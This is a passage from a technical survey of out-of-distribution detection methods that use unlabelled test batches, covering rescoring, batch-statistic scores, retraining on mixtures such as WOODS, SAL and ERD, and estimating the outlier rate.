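| ID data and base score | FPR95, base (%) | RTL | RTL++ | AUROC, base (%) | RTL | RTL++ |
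|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 51.4 | 12.3 | 13.5 | 90.9 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 33.0 | 18.0 | 16.1 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ODIN | 35.8 | 37.9 | 35.8 | 91.0 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 80.2 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 75.7 | 84.5 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet, softmax | 77.0 | 46.9 | 46.0 | 79.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| ImageNet, energy | 71.0 | 57.4 | 56.1 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 85.5 |

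The gains are large for a method that adds only one regression, but ODIN on CIFAR-10 shows that they are not guaranteed. Softmax was the weakest base score on all three ID datasets and gained the most, ending up ahead of energy. The benefit of RTL++ depends on p. On ImageNet with softmax, the 2022 preprint used p = 80, and RTL++ raised FPR95 from 46.8% to 48.3%. The later paper used p = 95 and got a small improvement. A developer without labelled outliers has no direct way to choose p, so plain RTL is the safer default.

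The method works well when the outliers are very similar to one another. In the preprint, Fan and colleagues used images of uniform random noise as outliers. Softmax had an AUROC of 89.1% but an FPR95 of 99.6%, apparently because the noise images all received similar scores, which were more outlier-like than those of most ID inputs but less so than those of the most unusual 5%. The regression lowered FPR95 to 0.01%, presumably because the noise images also had similar features, so the fit could separate them from the rest.

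The regression can help even when most of the test inputs are outliers. With 5,000 test inputs in total, it improved the softmax and energy scores when only 20–40% of the inputs were ID, but made the results worse when the share was lower. The pretrained classifier indicates which inputs are more likely to be ID, so the regression does not have to assume that the larger group is ID.

Sample size matters more. The CIFAR network has 128 features, and in the preprint, rescoring with about 128 inputs made no difference, as expected from the algebra. With somewhat more inputs, AUROC could fall, and it improved consistently only above 500 ID inputs.

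For inputs that arrive in small batches, an online variant keeps two running sums, ZᵀZ and Zᵀs. It adds each new batch's contribution to both, recomputes β̂ and scores the batch. The regression needs nothing else from earlier inputs, so the detector can discard the images. On CIFAR-10 with softmax, batches of 32 gave an FPR95 of 15.1%, compared with 12.3% for the full set. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 55.8% and 51.6%.

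These results do not show that 32 inputs are enough. A separate batch of 32 would normally leave the base scores unchanged, and the online variant did well because its later batches drew on thousands of earlier inputs. The first few hundred inputs in a stream get little or no benefit, and the detector does not go back to correct their scores. (Detectors that change their weights or store individual test inputs are the subject of "Updating the detector during testing".)

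### Scores that take the batch as their reference

RTL starts from the scores of a classifier that knows the ID classes. Other methods score an input by how unusual it is within the batch. Fan and colleagues compared RTL with three older outlier detectors of this kind (isolation forests, local outlier factor and Gaussian mixtures), which reached AUROCs of only 56–62% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the failure to the outliers forming groups, much like additional classes, rather than being a few scattered points.

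Ranking inputs by p_test/p_in requires ID data, and a method that uses only the batch can at most estimate 1/p_test. In the earlier example with outliers around 2, the test data are denser at 2 than at 0 once π exceeds about 0.30, so typical outliers then look more normal than typical ID inputs. Likewise, a score based on the batch alone can rate the sixty flower photographs in the orchard example as normal because they form a cluster.

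Batch normalisation, a standard component of neural networks, provides a simple score of this type. It subtracts the batch mean from each feature and divides by the batch standard deviation. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, use the squared length of the result as a basic outlier score:

s(x_i) = ‖(x_i − μ)/σ‖²

Suppose there is one feature, all ID inputs lie at 0, and outliers make up a share π of the batch. If the outliers all lie at the same point a, the batch mean is μ = πa and the variance is σ² = π(1 − π)a². Each ID input then scores π/(1 − π) and each outlier scores (1 − π)/π, however far a is from 0. If half of the outliers lie at a and half at −a, the mean is 0, so ID inputs score 0 and outliers score 1/π.

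| π | ID score, outliers alike | Outlier score, outliers alike | ID score, outliers on both sides | Outlier score, outliers on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.4 |

The ranking reverses as soon as similar outliers form a majority, but the score still works at π = 0.7 when the outliers are spread evenly around the ID inputs. Requiring an ID majority therefore mainly protects against outliers that resemble one another.

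Li and colleagues build this idea into a network called ACR, which trains on many small tasks. In each task, most inputs come from one class and the rest from others, and the network learns to map the majority to a fixed centre. At test time, the weights stay fixed and only the batch statistics change. The training is needed, because switching a pretrained network from its stored statistics to those of the test batch lowered AUROC on noise-corrupted CIFAR-100 images with 1% outliers from 75.6% to 62.5%. ACR reached 87.7%, and 85.6% with 20% outliers, the highest share Li and colleagues tested.

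A small batch can contain a misleadingly high share of outliers by chance. If inputs are independent and the outlier rate π is below one half, the probability that at least half of a batch of B inputs are outliers is at most exp(−2B(0.5 − π)²). For π = 0.2, this bound is 0.17 with ten inputs and 0.0007 with forty. In the experiments, AUROC was 66.4% with one outlier in each batch of three, 84.8% with one in each batch of sixteen, and roughly constant for batches of forty or more. The bound does not apply when outliers arrive in bursts, because a burst of flowers can fill a batch even if flowers are rare overall.

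ACR is designed for cases where the ID inputs have changed, such as when scans come from a new hospital, so it defines "normal" as whatever most of the batch contains. On network traffic recorded several years after the training period, 1% of it attacks, ACR had an AUROC of about 62%, while all ten conventional detectors were below 50%. But if a leaf classifier is given a batch of mostly flowers, the leaves count as the outliers under ACR's definition.

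Mutual scoring applies the same principle to parts of images. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MuSc*, look for defects in photographs of industrial products. They divide each image into patches and use a pretrained network to compute a feature vector for each patch. Every other image in the batch then scores the patch by the distance to its own most similar patch:

a(patch, image j) = min over patches q in image j of ‖patch − q‖

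The patch's score is the average of the lowest X% of these distances. Li and colleagues use only the lowest X% because a normal patch may have close matches in only some of the images. The image's score is that of its highest-scoring patch. A final step averages this score with those of the most similar images, which reduces false alarms from small blemishes.

MuSc reached an AUROC of 97.8% on MVTec AD and 92.8% on VisA, two standard inspection datasets. The best earlier methods that used no normal example images reached 91.8% and 78.1%. Conditions favoured MuSc because normal pixels made up 97.26% of the test images in MVTec AD and 99.45% in VisA, so even an image with a defect supplied mostly normal patches. Defects also tend to differ from one another. A flower among leaves, by contrast, consists almost entirely of unusual patches, and other flowers may match them.

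Mutual scoring can miss a group of similar outliers even when they make up well under half the batch. With 101 images and X = 30, the average covers the 30 closest matches. If 31 of the images show the same flower, each finds 30 close matches among the others and gets a low outlier score. A higher X would expose the flowers, but it would also raise the scores of uncommon, legitimate kinds of leaf. *MuSc-V2* (2025) extends mutual scoring to 3D data and adds steps to reduce false detections, but it still relies on normal parts having more matches in the batch than defects do.

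### A verdict on the batch and a verdict on each input

Sometimes a developer can tell that a batch contains outliers without knowing which inputs they are. Suppose ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and outliers follow N(0.5, 1). A threshold on single inputs with a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 12.6% of the outliers, and more data cannot improve this because the input value x is already the best possible score. But a test that flags a batch of 100 inputs when their mean exceeds 0.16 also has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and it detects a batch made up entirely of outliers more than 99.9% of the time.

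Such a test needs far more data when outliers are rare. At π = 0.1 the mean moves by only 0.05, and it takes about 3,500 inputs to detect the change 90% of the time. The number of inputs needed grows roughly with 1/π². The test can also miss an outlier that is obvious on its own. A single outlier at 10 among 1,000 inputs moves the mean by only a third of a standard error.

A two-sample test is a general way to make this kind of comparison between a batch and a set of known ID inputs. A typicality test compares the batch's average log-likelihood under a generative model (one that assigns a probability density to each input) with its usual value on ID data. Either test can justify stopping a system or inspecting a batch, but neither identifies the cause of the difference. For example, ID inputs that have drifted to N(0.5, 1) would give the same result as a batch of outliers.

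Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, tried to use evidence from a batch to judge individual inputs. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. With normalisation statistics from the training data, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 gave CIFAR-10 images 3.48 bits and photographs of house numbers 2.44, so it assigned the outliers higher likelihood. When each batch used its own statistics, CIFAR-10 images barely changed, at 3.51, but house numbers rose to 11.10. Song and colleagues trace such an effect to variance in a small theoretical example, where normalising a batch that varies less than the training data stretches it and so moves it to less likely values.

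The score for an input is the change in its likelihood when the share of test inputs in the batch goes from 10% to 90%, with training images making up the rest. On house numbers, this score had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.07 for the plain likelihood. Its AUROC was at least 0.89 on all 16 combinations of model and outlier set.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the other test inputs in each batch always came from the same source as the input being scored, so the score mostly measured whether the whole source was unusual. The method needs no ID majority and works best when outliers fill the batch. When it compared 0% test inputs with 15%, AUROC for CIFAR-10 against ImageNet images was 0.74 with one model and 0.62 with another. Song and colleagues conclude that the method can detect outliers even when they are a small part of the test data, but their experiments don't show this because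 they never put ID inputs in a batch with outliers. In a mixed batch, the outliers would change the normalisation for the ID inputs too.

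## Retraining on an unlabelled mixture

Rescoring a batch leaves the network unchanged, so it helps little when the base scores rank flowers below leaves. Retraining changes the network using stored inputs, and the new detector can then score each later input on its own. But the developer needs the labelled training data, time for another training run, and enough outliers among the stored inputs.

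*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) describes how a hospital might do this. A classifier diagnoses X-rays as they arrive, and the hospital stores the images. At the end of each week, it fine-tunes a detector on that week's unlabelled images. Doctors examine and label the images that the detector flags and add them to the training data, while the detector screens for further cases. This suits a contagious disease, which produces several similar outliers in one week, but would do little for an outlier that occurs only once.

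### Why the stored inputs cannot simply serve as outliers

Outlier Exposure applies a penalty that favours equal class probabilities to auxiliary images, and it assumes that none of these images are ID. Applying the penalty to the stored inputs would violate this assumption, because nine in ten of them are ID at π = 0.1.

Suppose the leaf classifier gives this penalty a weight of 0.5 and cannot distinguish stored leaves from labelled ones. For each kind of leaf, the loss then puts a weight of 1 on the correct class and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on equal probabilities. It is minimised when the correct class has a probability of (1 + 0.45/5)/1.45, or about 0.75. Only the penalty applies to flowers, so they get 0.2 per class. In this ideal case, predictions for flowers are still less confident than those for leaves, but confidence on leaves is needlessly low. A flexible network can also memorise which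 individual images are labelled, and may then fit both samples without learning what distinguishes a flower.

How much this matters depends on how closely the outliers resemble ID inputs. Țifrea and colleagues trained a network to separate labelled ID images from an unlabelled sample, half of it outliers. When the outliers came from a different dataset, AUROC was 1.00 in all three tests. When 50 classes of CIFAR-100 were ID and the other 50 were outliers, AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary ensemble of classifiers that ignored the unlabelled images.

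### Limiting the damage with constraints

WOODS also pushes the detector to flag the whole mixture, but it limits what this may cost on labelled data. Let A(x) be a smooth measure of how firmly the detector accepts x, and F(x) = 1 − A(x) a measure of how firmly it flags x. With N_mix unlabelled inputs x̃ and N_in labelled inputs x, training solves

minimise (1/N_mix) Σ A(x̃)

subject to (1/N_in) Σ F(x) ≤ α and (1/N_in) Σ ℓ(x, y) ≤ c

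Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, and α and c are limits that the developer sets. Katz-Samuels and colleagues define A(x) = 1/(1 + exp(w·E(x))), where E is the energy and w is a learned slope, taken here as positive. An input with energy 0 lies on the boundary. The network can raise the energy of stored flowers freely, but if it raises the energy of stored leaves, it also raises the energy of similar labelled leaves and breaks the first constraint.

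The shape of A also helps, because stored leaves that the detector already accepts firmly have little influence on training. With w = 1, the gradient of A is about fourteen times larger at energy 0 than at energy −4.

Gradient descent needs a single loss, so Katz-Samuels and colleagues turn the constraints into penalties with the augmented Lagrangian method. Let u be the amount by which a constraint's average exceeds its limit, with negative values meaning that there is room to spare. The penalty is

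ψ(u) = λu + βu²/2 if λ + βu ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise

Its slope is λ + βu, or zero in the second case. Each constraint has its own λ and β, and training repeats three steps:

1. For each small batch of mixture and labelled inputs, compute the average of A plus the two penalties, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.
2. After each pass through the data, raise λ for a constraint that the network violates and lower it for one that it satisfies.
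3. If the violation exceeds a tolerance, multiply that constraint's β by a factor such as 1.1 or 1.5.

The penalty weight on a violated constraint therefore grows with each pass. The developer chooses the limits, which have a direct meaning, and the training procedure finds the weights.

However, the false-alarm rate can exceed the limit α. Every ID input with positive energy adds at least 0.5 to the sum of F, so an average of 0.05 allows the detector to flag up to 10% of the labelled inputs. The experiments also used a tolerance of 0.05, which raises this maximum to 20%. A developer should therefore set the final threshold on held-out ID inputs instead of using energy 0.

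Katz-Samuels and colleagues extend the guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues to this smooth loss for two-class problems, and the excess error again contains the factor 1/π. The bound requires a limit on how flexibly the network can fit arbitrary labels, a condition that deep networks generally do not satisfy. Katz-Samuels and colleagues conjecture that training on classification and detection together, penalising large weights and using a low learning rate all help limit this flexibility.

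### How much WOODS gains, and from what

The main experiment used CIFAR-100 as ID data and π = 0.1. Half of the 50,000 training images kept their labels and the other half went into the mixtures. Each mixture contained outliers from one of five sets (house numbers, textures and three sets of scene photographs), and the test used other images from the same set.

WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.53%, compared with 72.12% for energy without retraining and 59.63% for the best ID-only detector in the comparison. But Outlier Exposure, trained on the same contaminated mixture, reached 18.89%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on a mixture that contained the right outliers. The constraints in WOODS lowered FPR95 by a further 7 percentage points and preserved more of the classifier's accuracy, which was 74.79% with WOODS and 71.65% with Outlier Exposure.

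In a second experiment, the outliers were 300,000 varied images from the web. Here is FPR95 (%) on other images from that collection:

| π | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 |
| 0.1 | 72.2 | 64.2 | 55.5 |
| 0.2 | 65.4 | 56.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.5 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 45.0 |
| 1.0 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |

WOODS helped most when the mixture contained many ID images, and it had no advantage at π = 1, where there were none. At the outlier rate that gave the figure of 11.53%, WOODS missed 55.5% of the varied web images, even though the mixture contained images of the same kind. House numbers are probably much easier for a network to learn to recognise than a category as broad as "anything else", and deployed systems may receive outliers of many kinds.

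The experiments also had help that a deployed system would lack. Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose settings with a validation set that included known outliers from the same source as those in the mixture. ("Updating the detector during testing" compares WOODS with AUTO, which learns from the stream instead.)

### Filtering the mixture before training

SAL (Separate And Learn), the method of *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first picks out likely outliers and trains only on those:

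1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data, and average the gradients of its loss over those data. A gradient records how the weights would have to change to reduce the loss on an input.
2. For each unlabelled input, treat the classifier's predicted class as the true label, compute the gradient and subtract the ID average. Call the result g_i.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length one, that maximises Σ(g_i · v)². This is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the g_i.
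4. Give each input the filter score q_i = (g_i · v)².
5. Keep the inputs with q_i above a cut-off C, for example the value that 95% of labelled ID inputs fall below.
6. Train a yes-or-no outlier classifier to separate the labelled ID inputs from the candidates kept in step 5, while continuing to train the ordinary classifier.

The gradient is informative because it tends to be small when a prediction is confident. For the last layer, it is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the predicted label. If a leaf gets a probability of 0.98 for one class and 0.005 for each of the other four, this difference has length 0.022. If a flower gets 0.6 for one class and 0.1 for each of the others, the length is 0.45, about twenty times as much. A flower that gets 0.98 for one class also tends to have a small gradient, so the filter can miss it.

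The direction v separates outliers only if their gradients dominate the sum in step 3. Suppose the outliers' gradients all have length a along one direction, and the ID gradients have typical length b along a perpendicular direction. Then v points towards the outliers if πa² > (1 − π)b². At π = 0.1, the outliers' gradients must be more than three times as long as the ID gradients, and at π = 0.01, about ten times as long.

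With textures as outliers and CIFAR-100 as ID data, the filter made the errors below. The fourth column follows from the first three.

| π | Outliers missed by the filter | ID inputs kept as candidates | ID share of the candidates | Final FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.1% | 48% | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3.7% | 32% | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 4.5% | 19% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.7% | 6% | 5.64% |

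At π = 0.05, nearly half of the candidates were ID images, yet the final detector was almost as good as at π = 0.5, so Step 6 evidently tolerates a lot of contamination. If the filter had the same error rates at π = 0.01, about 83% of the candidates would be ID, and these experiments don't show whether the detector would still work.

In the main CIFAR-100 experiment, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for WOODS-alt, a variant of WOODS that adds a separate outlier classifier to the network and is the closer match to SAL. Most of the difference came from the Places365 scenes, where FPR95 was 3.53% with SAL and 29.58% with WOODS-alt. Classification accuracy was lower with SAL, at 73.71% compared with 75.22%.

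The filter and the second round of training both matter. FPR95 rose to 57.39% when the classifier got random labels in step 2 instead of its own predictions, and FPR95 was 33.58% when the filter score served as the detector, without step 6. SAL also did better than WOODS on outliers that resemble ID images. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as outliers, FPR95 was 24.51% for SAL and 38.92% for WOODS. Du (2025) repeated the main experiment with a different network, ResNet-18, in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* and obtained 5.13% for SAL and 11.59% for WOODS.

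### What SAL's guarantees require

SAL's theorems bound the errors of the filter and then those of the final detector. They use these quantities:

- R* is the lowest expected classification loss on ID data that any setting of the weights can achieve.
- κ bounds how quickly the gradients change as the weights change.
- ζ is a lower bound on the distance between the average gradient on ID data and the average gradient on the mixture, both computed with predicted labels. It must hold for every classifier whose ID loss is low enough.
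- Q is the largest possible filter score, and d is the number of weights.
- Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8κR*, where η lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies (1 − η)²ζ² > 8κR*.

Given enough data, the separability theorem states that with probability at least 0.9

share of ID inputs kept ≤ 8κR*/C + O((1/C)√(d/N_in)) + O((1/C)√(d/((1 − π)N_mix)))

share of outliers missed ≤ δ + O((1/π)√(d/N_in)) + O(max{√d, Δ/π} / (π√((1 − π)N_mix)))

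with δ = max{0, 1 − Δ/π}/(1 − C/Q). The O-terms shrink as the samples grow, and what remains is 8κR*/C and δ. The filter therefore works if the classes are easy to learn and the mixture's average gradient lies far from the ID average.

The proof compares average scores. ID inputs have a low average score when R* is low, so only a small share can exceed C. Since the mixture's average gradient is at least ζ away from the ID average, the unlabelled inputs together must have substantial scores along v. ID inputs contribute little, so the outliers must account for the rest. A second theorem gives a condition under which δ is zero:

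ζ ≥ 2.011√(8κR*) + 1.011√π

The generalisation theorem covers the detector trained in step 6. With probability at least 0.89, its risk (the average loss on ID inputs plus that on outliers) exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most

3.5Lδ/(1 − δ) + 9(1 − π)LκR*/(π(1 − δ)C) + sampling terms

where L is the largest possible loss. The second term reflects ID inputs among the candidates. Its factor (1 − π)/π is 9 at π = 0.1 and 99 at π = 0.01, so rare outliers require a much lower R*.

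They also require far more data. If Δ is at least π, the theorem requires the number of labelled inputs to be proportional to d/π² and the number of unlabelled inputs to be roughly proportional to d/π⁴. Reducing π from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes 10,000 times as many unlabelled inputs, compared with about 100 times as many in the analysis by Blanchard and colleagues. These amounts are sufficient for the guarantee, but SAL may need less data in practice.

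### Can a developer check the conditions?

Du measured ζ for CIFAR-100 with textures as outliers and compared it with the required value, 1.011√π. At π = 0.05, ζ was 0.91 and the required value was 0.23. At π = 1, ζ was 4.18 and the required value was 1.01. Du concludes that the condition holds easily, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

The comparison omits the term with R*, on the grounds that large networks can bring it close to zero. A low training loss does not show that R* is close to zero, because R* is an expected loss on new data. The classifiers in these experiments misclassified about a quarter of new images. If κR* were only 0.02, the omitted term would be 0.80, and the required value at π = 0.05 would rise to 1.03, above the measured 0.91.

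The measurements also fit poorly with the definition of ζ. The mixture's average gradient is (1 − π) times the ID average plus π times the outlier average, so its distance from the ID average is proportional to π for a given classifier. The value of 4.18 at π = 1 would imply about 0.21 at π = 0.05, slightly less than the required 0.23. Sampling noise or differences between the trained networks might explain why the measured value is larger. If the proportionality holds, the condition fails for any π below about 0.06 in this example, even with R* = 0.

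Even when δ is zero, the sampling terms are too large to be informative. The last layer alone, with 128 features and 100 classes, gives d = 12,800. With 25,000 labelled images, √(d/N_in) is 0.72. Dividing by π = 0.1 gives 7.2 before any constants, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorems show which quantities matter, but they don't predict the low error rates in the experiments.

A developer can still compute the distance between the two average gradients without outlier labels. Repeating the calculation on two separate ID samples shows how large a distance noise alone produces. If the mixture's distance is no larger than that, the gradients probably give the filter little signal for identifying outliers.

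### Disagreement among classifiers trained on arbitrary labels

ERD (Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement), from Țifrea and colleagues, fine-tunes K copies of a classifier trained on the labelled data, and needs no filter or cap on false alarms. The developer assigns each copy a different class label c, then fine-tunes that copy on the labelled data plus the entire unlabelled batch, with every unlabelled image labelled c. With the leaf classifier, the developer would train one copy to label all the stored images as scab and another to label them all as healthy.

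This label is wrong for most stored leaves and conflicts with the labels of the many similar leaves in the labelled data. Networks tend to fit such conflicting labels late in training, but they fit a flower's arbitrary label early because the labelled data contains no similar images. Țifrea and colleagues therefore stop training when accuracy on held-out ID images peaks, since accuracy falls once a copy starts labelling ordinary leaves as c. This stopping rule needs no outlier labels and no estimate of π.

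The outlier score is the average disagreement between the copies' predicted probabilities f_1, ..., f_K:

s(x) = (2/(K(K − 1))) · Σ_{i<j} ½‖f_i(x) − f_j(x)‖₁

Suppose two copies each give a flower a probability of 0.9 for their own assigned class and 0.025 for each of the other four. Their disagreement is 0.875. If both give a leaf 0.9 for the leaf's true class, 0.07 for their own assigned class and 0.01 for each of the other three, their disagreement is only 0.06. Without early stopping, the copies would also disagree about stored leaves.

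For a two-layer network, Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists. They assume that the data form clusters of similar size, that each cluster contains only one class and that wrong labels make up a limited share of any cluster. A larger unlabelled batch can do harm because it can violate the last assumption. With 40,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled images from ten classes, about 10% of the labels on ID images are wrong. With 400,000 unlabelled ID images, about 82% would be wrong and the copies would probably learn them, so a developer with a large archive should use only part of it.

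In the experiments, half of each unlabelled set consisted of outliers. These are the AUROCs when half of a dataset's classes were ID and the other half were outliers:

| Dataset | Ensemble without unlabelled data | Labelled-versus-unlabelled classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

ERD was the only one of these methods to benefit from unlabelled data on all three datasets, though it gained only 0.03 on two of them. nnPU, a competing method that was given the true outlier rate, scored 0.96 on house numbers but 0.61 and 0.53 on the other two. Țifrea and colleagues report that ERD still works when there are far fewer outliers than images of any one ID class. SAL reached an AUROC of 93.13% on the same division of CIFAR-100, but the experimental set-up was different, so this does not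 show that SAL is better than ERD.

### When later outliers differ from the collected ones

All the guarantees in this section assume that later outliers come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by training on CIFAR-100 mixed with the varied web images and testing on the five other outlier sets. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* reports the same test for CIFAR-10. The table gives average FPR95 (%) over the five sets at π = 0.1, both when the mixture's outliers come from the same set as the test outliers and when they come from the web images.

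| Detector | CIFAR-100, same set | CIFAR-100, web images | CIFAR-10, same set | CIFAR-10, web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure on the mixture | 18.9 | 73.6 | 7.4 | 17.9 |
| Energy fine-tuning on the mixture | 19.7 | 62.7 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| WOODS | 11.5 | 54.3 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| SAL | 1.9 | – | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Best ID-only detector | 42.8 | 42.8 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

Most of the benefit disappears when the outliers change. On CIFAR-100, WOODS still improved on the plain energy score (72.1%), but it did worse than ASH, an ID-only method that removes many of the network's internal activations before scoring. On CIFAR-10, WOODS and SAL were only slightly ahead of KNN+, a nearest-neighbour score on a network with a different kind of ID training, although SAL's average AUROC (97.5%) was slightly below KNN+'s (98.0%). The ID-only detectors had twice as many labelled images, which may partly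 explain this. Even so, a developer who expects new kinds of outliers should compare a retrained detector with a strong ID-only one before replacing it.

WOODS-alt beat the energy version when the outliers in the mixture matched those in the test, but Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect it to do worse when they differ, and saw this in some experiments. Its outlier classifier is of no use until it has been trained on outliers, whereas the energy score works moderately well without them. The mismatch was more extreme in Shah's apple-leaf test, where the outliers in the mixture were general images from ImageNet-O rather than flowers.

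Drifted ID inputs in the mixture cause a different problem. Suppose 5% of the stored images are flowers and 10% are leaves under unfamiliar light. The constraints in WOODS protect only inputs that resemble the labelled leaves, so flagging all the drifted leaves improves its objective twice as much as flagging all the flowers. SAL's filter may keep the drifted leaves as candidates if the classifier is unsure about them. Few labelled images resemble them, so the copies in ERD may learn to disagree about them early. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed two birds with one scone*, aim to use such data both to classify drifted inputs correctly and to detect outliers. That requires a way to tell drifted inputs from outliers (see "When ordinary inputs change too").

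## Estimating the outlier rate and setting the threshold

Rescoring and retraining both change the scale of the scores, so the developer has to choose a new threshold. The developer may need to know the outlier rate π to do this, depending on what the threshold should guarantee.

### Which tasks need the outlier rate

Neither ranking the inputs nor setting a fixed false-alarm rate requires π, but a calibrated probability does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is an outlier is

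1 − (1 − π) · p_in(x)/p_test(x)

In the earlier example with outliers around 2 and π = 0.1, an input of 1.645 is 1.5 times as common in the test data as in the ID data. Its probability of being an outlier is therefore 1 − 0.9/1.5, or 40%. A developer who wrongly believed that π was 0.3 would calculate 53% from the same data.

Guaranteeing a detection rate also requires knowing π, or at least an upper bound on it. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) for a batch doesn't require a separate estimate of π, because the scores provide enough information about how many outliers there are.

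### Why the test data do not determine π

Suppose the ID data consist of plain and spotted leaves in equal parts, and the test data are 45% plain leaves, 45% spotted leaves and 10% flowers. For any candidate value of π, the mixture equation gives the outlier distribution that would explain the test data, (P_test − (1 − π)P_in)/π:

| Candidate π | Plain leaves among outliers | Spotted leaves among outliers | Flowers among outliers | Possible? |
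|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −50% | −50% | 200% | no |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | yes |
| 0.2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | yes |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | yes |

The test data show that the outlier rate π is at least 0.1, but it could be any higher value, because some outliers could look exactly like ordinary leaves. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain, White and colleagues, 2016) proves that every such mixture has this problem. In the notation used here, the values of π that fit the data run from π_min to 1, where π_min is 1 minus the lowest value of p_test/p_in.

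The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, meaning that the outlier distribution contains no hidden share of the ID distribution. Then π equals π_min, which is 0.1 in the table. If the outlier distribution does contain a hidden share h, the results of Jain and colleagues imply that π_min = π(1 − h). They propose reporting π_min in either case, because the data do determine it.

Irreducibility can fail even when outliers are often easy to spot. Suppose ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and outliers have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. Many outliers lie far from 0, but the outlier density is at least half the ID density everywhere, so h = 0.5. A true outlier rate of 0.1 will look like 0.05 however much unlabelled data the developer collects, and the developer would need labels or outside knowledge to tell the two rates apart.

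### Storey's estimator

One way to estimate π_min is to look at a region where ID inputs are common and outliers are rare. If 50% of ID inputs fall in that region but only 46% of test inputs do, the test data probably includes outliers that fall elsewhere.

Storey's estimator finds such a region with p-values. The developer first sets aside a clean reserve, a held-out set of n known ID inputs that test data never alter. The conformal p-value of a test input x is its rank among the reserve scores:

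p(x) = (1 + number of reserve inputs that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 reserve inputs score at least as high as x, the p-value of x is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.013. An ID test input is equally likely to have any rank among the reserve inputs, so about half of all ID inputs have p-values above 0.5. Outliers should mostly have small p-values.

Suppose 460 of 1,000 test inputs have p-values above 0.5. If all 460 are ID, there should be about 920 ID inputs in total, so the estimate of π is 1 − 460/500 = 0.08. In general, with m test inputs and a cut-off λ,

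estimated π = 1 − (number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ))

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that adds 1 to the count, which lowers the estimate slightly, to 0.078. Storey's estimator is the earlier lower bound, 1 − A/(1 − F), with the false-alarm rate F set to λ and no allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 test inputs and a reserve of 1,000, the standard error is about 0.04, so an estimate of 0.08 is weak evidence that there are any outliers.

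Outliers that resemble ID inputs bias the estimate downwards. If a share u of the outliers have p-values above λ, the estimate averages π(1 − u/(1 − λ)). The 460 p-values above 0.5 could come from 450 of 900 ID inputs and 10 of 100 outliers, which would make the true rate 0.1. If 30 of the 100 outliers had p-values above 0.5, the estimate would fall from 0.08 to 0.04. The estimate would be negative for a detector that ranks most outliers as less unusual than the typical ID input, as Shah's softmax detector did with flowers. Raising λ to 0.9 usually reduces the bias, but the estimate then depends on about 90 inputs and its standard error more than doubles.

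### Kernel mean estimation

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, estimate π without an outlier score, by automating the test in the table of leaves and flowers. They use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A distribution's kernel mean is a vector that summarises how similar its inputs are, on average, to every possible input. The method has three steps:

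1. For a candidate π, compute the kernel mean of the implied outlier distribution by subtracting (1 − π) times the ID mean from the test mean and dividing by π.
2. Find the weighted average of the observed inputs, with no negative weights, whose kernel mean comes closest to this vector, and record the distance between the two.
3. Repeat with other candidates, and return the value of π below which the distance starts to rise steeply.

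With unlimited data, the distance is zero for every candidate at or above π, since each implies a possible distribution. Below π, the subtraction leaves negative amounts of some kinds of input, which no weighted average can match. Finite samples make this change less sharp, so Ramaswamy and colleagues look for a rise in the distance's slope instead of the distance itself, which makes the result less sensitive to the exact cut-off.

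Under irreducibility alone, an estimator can converge to π, but the convergence may be arbitrarily slow. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore assume separability, which means that some smooth function stays near its minimum on outliers and is clearly higher, on average, on ID inputs. If the function equals its minimum on all outliers, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample.

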